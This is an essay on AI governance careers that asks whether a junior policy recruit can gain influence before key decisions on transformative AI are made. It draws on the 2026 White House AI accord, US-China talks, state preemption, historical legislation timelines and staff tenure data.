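On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, have outside auditors assess it and have independent board committees review the results. Trump called the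 accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committees by then.

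A company could leave the accord without breaking the law, a later president could drop it, and Congress could replace it with a statute. It could still have a lasting effect if the standards written this winter become the starting point for that statute. The recruit has probably missed her chance to shape those standards, and so has any senior hire who isn't already in post. Nobody can judge whether the standards will last until they have seen them.

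The dialogue with China has so far produced a principle. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the talks would take place by November. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to share good practice in testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

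After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both armed forces adopt this as doctrine, it could become the kind of early norm that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. Much would depend on what counts as a major operation and how each side could check that the other was complying, and people will need years to work that out.

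A deal to share power looks much further away. On the same visit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If American leaders already think they are very likely to win, the chance to agree on an equal split may be disappearing, or may already be gone, long before anyone builds transformative AI.

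State AI laws in the US are the clearest example of how an early decision could limit what the recruit can do later. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws, which would have lasted until 2035, when she will be 33 and nine years into her career. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

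The sponsors of that draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that reversed much of this. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep more protective rules. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

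States have changed course quickly too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

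So much reversal within two years suggests that ordinary AI laws don't yet bind anyone very tightly. Laws about who may decide are a greater danger to later decisions. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said of the proposed federal override, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress passed a three-year override in 2027, states would regain their powers in 2030, when the recruit will be 28 and still early in her career. On several of the forecasts above, transformative AI would already have arrived by then.

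## How long major governance decisions take

The European Union took slightly more than three years to turn a proposed AI law into one in force. If governments make decisions about transformative AI at a similar pace, many choices will still be open years after it arrives, and *g* will be positive without anyone having planned it. If they move as fast as the US Congress did after the attacks of September 2001, they could make a decision in six weeks, and only people already in the right posts would be able to influence it.

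### The stages of a decision

A large governance decision usually has six stages. The first is a trigger, such as an accident, an election or a new technology. The problem then reaches the agenda, meaning officials start spending time on it. Someone drafts a law or treaty, and the people with formal authority adopt it. Agencies and companies implement it, and governments later revise it. The stages needn't come in this order, and people have sometimes done much of the drafting before the trigger.

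The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of how a problem leads to an adopted policy. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises it as three independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, analysts and experts work out possible solutions. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. The streams come together in a policy window, a period when there is a recognised problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians.

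Many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to develop a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist already (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

A decision window can be much longer than a policy window. Governments argued for decades about how to control nuclear weapons but were ready to act only now and then. Kingdon's theory gives no figure for how long a policy window lasts. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge critics' complaint that studies based on the theory don't define and measure its main concepts consistently. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis drops the assumption that windows are brief and tests whether policy can change while one stays open continuously, using the case of US national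 security. The window for AI policy could stay open in this way, since each new model may give politicians another reason to act.

Staff have more influence at some stages than at others. Signé describes a model in which many people help to set the agenda, only those with formal authority make the decision, and participation widens again during implementation. The recruit's opportunities would probably follow the same pattern. Before a trigger, she could work at a think tank, writing definitions and draft clauses that nobody has asked for yet. Legislators, party leaders and their most senior aides would do the final bargaining over a bill, probably without her.

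After the bill passed, agency staff would decide what many of its words meant in practice. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that specifies which goods American companies may not export, and to where. A recruit there could affect how a law works without having helped pass it.

Staff have less control over the trigger and the agenda. Thomas Birkland, whose research Signé reviews, found that a crisis doesn't automatically open a policy window, and that the chance of one opening depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Another study in the same review found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced Congress's attention when the discussion was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

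### Six weeks in 2001

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act greatly expanded the surveillance powers of American law enforcement. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) traces it to the day of the attacks, when Bush told his attorney general, John Ashcroft, to make sure nothing like them could happen again. Ashcroft turned to Viet Dinh, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy. Two days later, Dinh said a package of legislation would be ready the next day.

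Congress received a 31-page draft on 19 September, and Ashcroft wanted it passed within the week. All the Democrats and a few Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee objected to the timetable and won a delay of about a week.

Dinh could move this fast because he could draw on earlier work. His team asked agents and prosecutors around the country for ideas and collected about fifty proposals, most of which had been made before. Many provisions came from the anti-terrorism legislation of 1996, including roving wiretaps, which follow a person from one telephone to another. One of the lawyers who helped Dinh had worked on the measures that followed the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Some of the drafting was therefore more than five years old when the law was adopted, six weeks after the trigger.

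The drafters weren't beginners either. Dinh was 33. According to the Los Angeles Times' *At Home in War on Terror*, he had already clerked at the Supreme Court, taught law at Georgetown and worked for Republican senators during the Whitewater investigation and President Clinton's impeachment trial. Beryl Howell, who worked on the legislation for Senator Patrick Leahy, was 44. Michael Chertoff, a co-author who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, was 47.

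The recruit won't be 33 until 2035. If a comparable shock hits AI policy in 2028, people with careers like these will probably write the response, and the senior hire will have been the better choice. If it comes in 2035, the recruit could be the one with a draft ready.

But Dinh had been in his post for less than four months when the attacks came, and his earlier jobs had not centred on terrorism, so his career doesn't show that years of specialising in one subject are the best preparation. His office had mainly dealt with selecting judges, and a former employee called it "a backwater", so it wasn't an obvious place to wait for a crisis either. Dinh relied on colleagues and old bills for much of the specialist knowledge. A junior person can therefore contribute to a fast decision by writing something years beforehand that a senior person later uses. A 25-year-old who had helped to draft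 the 1995 measures would have been 31 when Dinh's team reused that kind of work.

A proposal can be ready and still be a bad one. Wong argues that neither Congress nor the administration systematically examined whether the new powers were necessary or would work. Civil liberties groups met three days after the attacks and produced a ten-point statement, which more than 150 organisations endorsed. But a statement of principles is hard to insert into a statute. Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had more to bargain with because he was writing his own bill.

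Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in six weeks but took much longer to revise it. It had put expiry dates on several of the surveillance powers, which forced later votes. It took until 2015 to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which officials had justified under one section of the act. Someone who was 25 and had no influence when the act passed was 39 by then.

### Twenty-two years of nuclear diplomacy

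Work on international control of nuclear weapons began quickly too. The US secretary of state set up a committee on 7 January 1946. Its consultants produced a full proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), by 16 March, less than ten weeks later. Bernard Baruch presented a revised American plan to the United Nations on 14 June (Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*), but the Soviet Union rejected it.

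The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, came into existence 11 years later, on 29 July 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. In October 1958, Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, secured resolutions in 1959, 1960 and 1961, and the General Assembly approved the last of them unanimously.

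The United States and the Soviet Union did not submit their first drafts of a nuclear nonproliferation treaty until 1965. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The State Department notes that the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

A diplomat who was 25 when Baruch presented his plan in 1946 was 36 when the IAEA was founded and 47 when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. He might have started as a junior aide and could have been senior enough to negotiate by 1968. The recruit will be 25 in 2027. If the control of AI followed the same timetable from that year, the equivalent of the IAEA would arrive in 2038 and the equivalent of the treaty in 2049.

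The three dates belong to three different decisions, so they support the continuing-decisions reply less strongly than they seem to. Baruch's plan would have put the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority while only one country had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and governments never adopted anything as ambitious afterwards. The IAEA had a narrower job, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted that five countries already had nuclear weapons. So the diplomat had 22 years to influence nuclear policy, but only about three to help prevent a second country from getting the bomb, and the failure to do so limited what he could achieve later.

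Years of argument can also produce ideas that nobody has at the start. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the halves apart with tractors, so that the other side's spy planes could see the result.

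Ord thinks many people who call an AI agreement between the United States and China unverifiable have spent less than a day on the question. He suggests that the two countries might destroy equal amounts of computing capacity, much as the superpowers destroyed bombers. But he thinks destroying the bombers took more than a clever idea, because politicians first had to become willing to consider destroying weapons they had already built.

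He gives no dates for the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969 and in 1991 signed the treaty that led the United States to cut up hundreds of bombers. Politics surely accounts for more of those 22 years than the difficulty of coming up with the idea. Still, the recruit could start studying how to verify an AI treaty at 24, long before anyone would let her negotiate one. If a policy window then opened suddenly, her work would be more useful than another paper saying that verification is a problem.

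### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these requirements, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

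The amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If these dates do not change again, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the original proposal, and the last more than seven years after.

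The recruit was 19 when the Commission made that proposal, and she will be 26 when the last of these duties apply. She missed the drafting and adoption, but she could have joined a regulator or a standards body in 2026 and worked on what the duties will require. The Omnibus, which amended the law, took only eight months from proposal to entry into force, so she would have had less time to influence it.

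The technology also changed while legislators were working on the act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the final act has a chapter on such models. The duties in that chapter began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties at the centre of the original proposal. So someone who joined the work in early 2023 would have been late for most of the act but in time to work on the general-purpose chapter, which may prove the most important.

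The table compares these cases with a few others from 80,000 Hours. The last column shows how old someone who was 25 in the starting year would have been in the final year.

| Start | End | Time taken | Age at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 attacks | Presidential order to freeze terrorist assets | 12 days | 25 |
| September 2001 attacks | PATRIOT Act | 45 days | 25 |
| *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about meat-packing | Federal meat safety laws | 4 months | 25 |
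| First US draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965 | Treaty opens for signature, 1968 | Nearly 3 years | 28 |
| EU AI Act proposal, 2021 | Act enters into force, 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 28 |
| EU AI Act proposal, 2021 | High-risk duties apply, 2027–28 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | 31–32 |
| US Surgeon General links smoking to lung cancer | Congress restricts cigarette advertising | 9 years | 34 |
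| First Irish resolution on nuclear weapons, 1958 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, 1968 | 9 years 8 months | 35 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, 1968 | 22 years | 47 |

### Whether AI will follow the same timetable

How long a decision took depends heavily on when one starts counting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three, ten or 22 years, depending on whether one counts from the first American draft, the first Irish resolution or the Baruch Plan. Similarly, the nine years for cigarette advertising become about six if one counts from the Surgeon General's 1964 report to the 1970 law that banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. An employer who wants to know whether a recruit will be in time should count from the year she joins and ask which stages will remain.

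These cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they were unusually fast or important, and all of them ended with governments adopting something. If most policy windows close unused, as Cairney and Zahariadis write, then the typical attempt at major change has no end date to record. Leaving out the failures makes government look quicker and more successful than it is, so the average of the nine rows shouldn't be treated as the expected length of an AI decision.

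The nuclear comparison is also weak because nuclear weapons couldn't design better nuclear weapons. People had to do the research, and governments had to build large plants to produce the material for each bomb. The problem still got worse during the negotiations, as the number of countries with nuclear weapons rose from one to five between 1946 and 1968, and Israel secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear explosive around 1967. But negotiators could lose ten years and still face much the same problem. If AI systems take over AI research, a one-year delay might leave the draft treaty covering machines nobody uses any more.

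AI could also help negotiators work faster by drafting clauses, comparing proposals, searching for compromises or helping design ways to check compliance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for advice and deal-making now, so that people are already using them when events speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in their own work.

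How much time this would save depends on how much of a decision still has to happen at human speed. Suppose a decision would normally take *D* years, AI can do a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The new duration is

*D* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI sped up 30% of the lawmaking process tenfold, a law that normally takes seven years from proposal to full effect would still take 5.1 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining work would take 4.9 years. The 30% is a guess, but elections, negotiations between governments and the time companies need to comply could easily account for the other 70%. If technology were meanwhile advancing at five times today's pace, those 5.1 years would contain more than 25 years of progress at the current rate, so the government would fall further behind technology even though it was working faster.

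Haste could also make the decisions worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert F. Kennedy on the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. He believed the Americans would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

In a fast-moving crisis, governments might act faster than the formula suggests because they can skip stages. Congress dropped most of its usual procedure in 2001, and a president can sometimes act within hours. But when officials have little time to think, they will depend more than usual on existing proposals and on advisers they already trust. That could make preparation more valuable but leave a recruit who is still learning the job with little to do.

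An employer should therefore use a different range of durations for each type of decision. Based on these cases, an emergency measure might take two weeks to four months. A major domestic law might take three to nine years from the trigger or first proposal, and the longer figures include the wait for its main duties to apply. A treaty might take three years if governments already have serious drafts, and 10 to 22 years if they are starting with a new idea.

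If the process starts in 2030, when the recruit is 28, an emergency measure would be finished that year. A major law would be finished between 2033 and 2039, when she is 31 to 37, and a treaty between 2033 and 2052, when she is 31 to 50. The later dates assume that the technology develops slowly enough for negotiators to finish.

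## How quickly a new policy recruit gains influence

If Congress starts work on a major AI law in 2030 and finishes it in 2033, the recruit will be 31 and seven years into her career. By then she might be drafting a section of the law or only arranging meetings for the people who draft it. The inequality *a* + *g* ≥ *r* doesn't capture this difference, because it treats the time she needs to gain influence, *r*, as a single number. She will gain influence gradually, so an employer needs a rough estimate of how much she will have in each year.

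### Why some kinds of influence take longer

A new recruit needs knowledge, contacts who trust her, a reputation and eventually formal authority. She usually gains them in about that order, and each tends to take longer than the one before.

Knowledge is what a new recruit gains fastest, because it depends mostly on her own effort. Some questions in AI policy are so new and narrow that a determined person can read nearly everything written about them in a few months.

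Contacts take longer to build because they also depend on other people's time. A committee staffer will take a recruit's call if she has been helpful and discreet before, but she can only prove herself when the staffer needs something. Her first policy job makes building contacts much easier. People in Washington often move between Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, so an intern she meets in 2026 may be working at the Commerce Department by 2029.

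Once a recruit has a reputation, people who have never worked with her will trust her judgment. But they need some evidence that her judgment is good, and policy work produces that evidence slowly. If she warns in 2027 that a clause is unworkable, nobody may find out whether she was right until companies have to comply with it in 2030.

Formal authority is usually the slowest to gain because it comes with a limited number of posts, and she often has to wait for someone to leave one. An election can speed this up or set her back, since many committee jobs change hands when control of the House or Senate switches parties. Washington is also fairly hierarchical about age and job title, so at 26 she could know more about AI audits than anyone else in a meeting and still be expected to let her director speak.

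How soon a new recruit can influence policy depends on the task. To get a better definition of "frontier model" into a bill, she needs knowledge and one contact who will use her draft. She probably needs authority, or someone with authority who will listen to her, to stop a senator from trading that definition away on the last night of negotiations.

### A career in a House office

The best data on how quickly policy staff rise come from the offices of US House members. A graduate often starts there as a staff assistant, who answers the phones, or a legislative correspondent, who answers letters from voters. She might then become a legislative assistant with a few policy subjects of her own. Above her are the legislative director, who supervises the office's legislative work, and the chief of staff, who runs the office and is the member's main policy adviser.

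People don't stay long in the junior posts. The Congressional Research Service used official pay records to see how long congressional staff had been in their posts on 31 March of each year from 2006 to 2016. The median was 0.9 years for staff assistants, 0.8 for legislative correspondents and 1.2 for legislative assistants. It was 1.7 years for legislative directors and 2.8 for chiefs of staff.

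These figures don't show how long it takes to reach the senior posts. About half of House staff answered a survey in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 House of Representatives Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019), which gives their average time at the House and their average time in their current post. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average time they had spent at the House before taking that post.

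| Post, including deputies or senior grades | Years at the House | Years in current post | Years at the House before this post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counsel | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Legislative director | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Chief of staff | 9.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

If the recruit joined a House office in 2026 and followed these averages, she would become a legislative director at about 29 and a chief of staff at about 30. She would reach both jobs in less than the eight years allowed in the first section's example.

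The pay records lead to a similar estimate. The median times in the three junior posts add up to 2.9 years, but this is too short because the records include people who are still partway through each job. If everyone stayed equally long, they would be halfway through on average, so the true total would be about 5.8 years. The survey's figure for legislative directors, 4.6 years, falls between the two.

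But the survey averages cover only people who reached these posts and were still in them, so they leave out anyone who quit after two years of answering letters. They also don't count experience gained elsewhere, which probably explains why counsel, who typically have law degrees, reach their posts so quickly. If the recruit takes two years off for a master's degree, as many people in policy do, she might be a legislative director at 31.

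She could have real responsibility well before then. According to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, most congressional staff who manage policy portfolios have only one or two years' experience in Congress, and about 60% of all congressional staff are under 35. At 26 she could plausibly be a member's adviser on AI. She might not do the job very well, since the brief also reports that longer-serving staff know measurably more about procedure and important policy topics. And even a chief of staff works for only one of 435 House members, who may not sit on a committee that handles AI.

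Federal agencies seem harder for young people to enter. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) note in *Getting Your Foot in the Door* that in 2023 the federal government had nearly seven times as many employees over 50 as under 30, and that it takes an average of 98 days to hire someone. A third of its employees were due to become eligible for retirement within four years. The recruit could rise quickly if many of them leave, but otherwise she will have many older colleagues ahead of her.

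Think tanks offer another way in. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a London-based AI governance research organisation, describes three-month fellowships and one-year posts for promising researchers. During 2025 GovAI lent some of its staff to the British government's technology department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. So someone who did a fellowship and then a one-year post could be working inside a government within about 15 months of entering the field, though as a visitor with little authority of their own.

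### Recruits who rose within a year

The most optimistic claim is that newcomers to AI policy can go from knowing very little to being leading experts in a niche, and contribute significantly to policy, within 12 months. People in the field say they have often seen this happen, with newcomers who were smart but not geniuses. Asya Bergal makes the more modest claim that many newcomers, even some university students, do useful work within a year.

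Both claims are believable for influence that depends mainly on knowledge, because nobody can have ten years' experience of a topic that is only two years old. But they are impressions, and fast risers are much easier to remember than people who left the field after a year. An employer can't work out from even a long list of successes whether one recruit in three rises this fast or one in fifty. "Useful work" is also a lower standard than influence, because a recruit can write an excellent memo that no official reads.

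Individual stories have the same problem. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, an alumna of ERA's fellowship went on to opportunities with the UN and the US government, then led work on an international AI safety report while at GovAI. ERA presents her as a success of its programme, and its short account gives no dates.

Asya Bergal collected similar stories from people whose work she considers high-impact. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He began AI safety research on the side in 2022, joined a training programme in early 2023 and then started Apollo, all in little more than a year. Someone had handed him a book about superintelligence in his first week of university, in 2015, and he had since prepared by taking degrees in cognitive science and computer science and starting a doctorate in machine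 learning. Counted from that first week, his rise took about eight years. An employer using his career to predict a 24-year-old's would need to know how much of that preparation she has already done.

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey had 329 respondents, so it didn't rely on a few chosen stories. Of the respondents, 25% listed a university group among the main influences on their careers, and 20% listed 80,000 Hours. But these answers don't show how long anyone took to become influential, and the survey would have missed most people who tried the field and left.

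GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took about 80 people on its three-month fellowships, or fewer than one for every 200 applications. If its fellows rise quickly, that may be largely because they were already exceptional. This matters less to an employer who can hire from the same small group, but it should make a funder cautious about expecting the same results from a programme ten times the size.

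### Todd's estimate of ten years in government

Todd seems to think that influence grows slowly. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, he guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. If the recruit follows that path, she would have this much influence in 2036, when she is 34.

The range is plausible. A new graduate might improve one briefing, while a senior official can decide what 50 people work on for a year. But Todd compared the graduate with someone who had already reached "a really influential position", and many people spend ten years in government without getting near one. An employer can therefore estimate a typical recruit's future influence by multiplying his figure by her chance of getting that far. If she has a one in five chance of becoming 50 times as influential as a graduate,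 and otherwise becomes three times as influential, the average is about 12 times.

He also observed that people who took up AI work around 2015 or 2016 are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety research teams and governments. This is good evidence that ten years can be enough, but not that ten years are necessary, because some of these people may have been influential by 2019. Again, he may not have heard much about the people who dropped out.

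They also joined at an unusually good time, when the field was tiny. As it grew, new organisations needed leaders and had few experienced people to choose from. Someone who joins in 2026 will have many ambitious peers and hundreds of more senior colleagues in the field, so she could rise more slowly than they did. But if governments respond to public concern by creating new AI offices, they will need to fill many senior posts quickly, and someone with three years' experience may be considered highly experienced.

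Jess Whittlestone, whom Todd discusses, reached AI policy indirectly. She studied philosophy at Oxford, tried several other things and worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Partway through this path, she might not have been counted as an AI governance recruit, so it isn't obvious in which year her influence curve should start.

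### How many recruits stay

Recruits have to stay in the field long enough to gain influence. Fellowship organisers publish encouraging figures on retention, though they measure different things. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's advertisement for it, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), says more than 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles afterwards. About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields, so some may come back.

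Neither figure shows what would have happened without the fellowship. Linos and her colleagues came closer by following 2,141 applicants to four American public-service fellowships and comparing the fellows with finalists who had narrowly missed out. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to work in government. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the programme began.

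This is some of the best evidence that an early post can affect where someone works in mid-career. Taking a similar fellowship at 24 would make a recruit more likely to be in government at 32. But 57% of the finalists who missed out also worked in government at some point, so not every alumnus in government is there because of a fellowship. The four programmes weren't about AI, and the study measured whether people had government jobs, not how much influence they had.

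For AI safety and governance, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines 647 people who took part in nine fellowships. About 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure rough because he judged by eye who counted as working in the field, and his data covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Some were still fellows at the time, which probably raises the figure. He also estimates that about 4.5% had gone to leading AI companies in roles outside their safety teams. Whether these people are still working on the field's aims is debatable, and an employer who thinks they aren't should count them as attrition.

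Clay's data don't show how many people leave each year, but Congress provides a pessimistic comparison. About 65% of congressional staff plan to leave within five years, according to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*. If they all left at a steady rate, about 19% would leave each year and only 12% would remain after ten years. Some may decide to stay, while others may have to leave early because their member loses an election. But staffers can leave Congress and still work in AI governance. A House staffer who moves to the Commerce Department to work on chip exports may well be more influential than before. So 19% is probably too high for AI governance, though nobody has followed its recruits long enough to say by how much.

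### A fast, flat curve and a slow, steep one

Todd's estimate covers how much influence a recruit has at the start and after ten years, but not how that influence grows in between, which matters a great deal. Suppose a new graduate has one unit of influence and someone ten years into the job has *m* units.

On a slow and steep curve, influence grows by the same percentage every year. After *t* years the recruit has

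*m*^(*t*/10)

If *m* is 10, her influence doubles about every three years. If *m* is 100, it grows by about 58% a year.

On a fast and flat curve, a recruit might go from one unit of influence to eight in her first year by becoming an expert in a niche, then take another nine years to reach ten. The eight is invented, but the curve has the same endpoints as the steep one with *m* = 10.

| Years in | Her age | Fast and flat, *m* = 10 | Slow and steep, *m* = 10 | Slow and steep, *m* = 100 |
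| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 8.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 29 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 8 | 32 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 10 | 34 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If the senior-hire argument is right about timing, transformative AI arrives in 2029 and every important decision window closes by then, so the recruit has three years. A senior hire who is already ten years along the same curve would work at that level for the same three years. On the fast curve, the recruit's total influence over the period would be about 70% of the senior hire's. On the steep curve, it would be about 14% if *m* is 10 and about 2% if *m* is 100.

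The argument therefore works only if Premise 3 includes the steep curve, where most of the growth in influence comes late. Ten years in government makes a person ten times as influential in both *m* = 10 columns, but in one of them the junior hire is worth 70% of a senior one even with only three years to work. If she is also much cheaper or easier to find, she could be the better choice.

The steep curve seems closer to the truth for work that depends on reputation and authority, such as chairing a negotiation or running an agency. For work that depends mainly on knowing a new subject well, the fast curve looks more realistic. House offices are somewhere in between, since people can manage a policy portfolio after a year or two but take nearly five years to become legislative directors.

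The timing of transformative AI also matters more on the steep curve. On the fast curve, the recruit is almost as useful in 2027 as she will ever be, so justifying her salary doesn't require transformative AI to arrive late. On the steep curve with *m* = 100, she would contribute about 12 times as much in her tenth year as in her first three years combined, if she is still in the field and there are still decisions to influence.

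Attrition can undo much of this growth. On the steep curve with *m* = 10, influence grows by about 26% a year. If 19% of recruits left each year, as the congressional figures suggest, an employer who hired 100 would have only 12 left after ten years. Those 12 would have ten units of influence each, or 120 in total, compared with 100 for the whole group on its first day.

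## Whether human staff will still matter after transformative AI

The 12 recruits who remain after ten years will have 120 units of influence between them only if ten years' experience still gives a person influence in 2036. If transformative AI has arrived by then, it may write better briefings than any of them. So the continuing-decisions reply also depends on whether mid-career staff can still affect decisions then.

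Policy staff contribute policy labour, meaning the research, analysis and drafting that go into a decision. Some also have authority, the power to make the decision or to be heard by whoever makes it. Authority comes from holding an office, a vote or a security clearance, from other people's trust, and from being accountable for mistakes. AI could take over policy labour just by doing it better and more cheaply. But AI would gain authority only if people gave theirs up or lost it, and some transfers would require a change in the law.

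Some of these sources of authority are safer from AI than others. Only elected members can vote in the House, however good AI becomes. A security clearance gives staff less protection, because a government can also approve an AI system to handle secret documents. An official could also come to trust an AI over her aide if its advice proves more accurate over several years. Accountability is harder to transfer to AI, since a senator can fire an aide but has little way to punish a chatbot. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI at their discretion but holds each employee personally responsible for the information that reaches her, according to VTDigger (2026).

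A junior hire mostly supplies policy labour, which complicates the choice between the two influence curves. The recruit on the fast, flat curve gets most of her influence from knowing a new subject well, and AI may soon supply that knowledge to everyone. Contacts, reputation and formal authority should keep more of their value, but they take years to build. So when transformative AI arrives, she is most likely to lose the influence she can gain fastest.

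### AI assists officials who still decide

In the mildest case, AI does much of the policy labour, staff direct and check it, and officials still decide. Congress already works a little like this. Both chambers have cleared chatbots for official work, and the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One congressional staffer told the Washington Examiner that about two-thirds of the staffers he had worked with used ChatGPT daily. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker saw no sign so far that AI-written text was influencing legislation, though he calls his analysis a first pass.

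Automating part of a job can make the person doing it more valuable. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd gives the example of radiologists, who remain in demand although AI is very good at reading images. They spend only about a third of their time on that, and the rest on things like talking to patients and colleagues. He also says software engineers feel busier than before, because each manages several AI agents and can't review the code fast enough.

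Something similar may be happening with legislation. TaxProf Blog (2026) describes a flood of AI-written drafts reaching legislative counsel, the lawyers who put members' proposals into statutory language. Those drafts can miss legal nuances, so somebody has to know the existing law well enough to find the mistakes.

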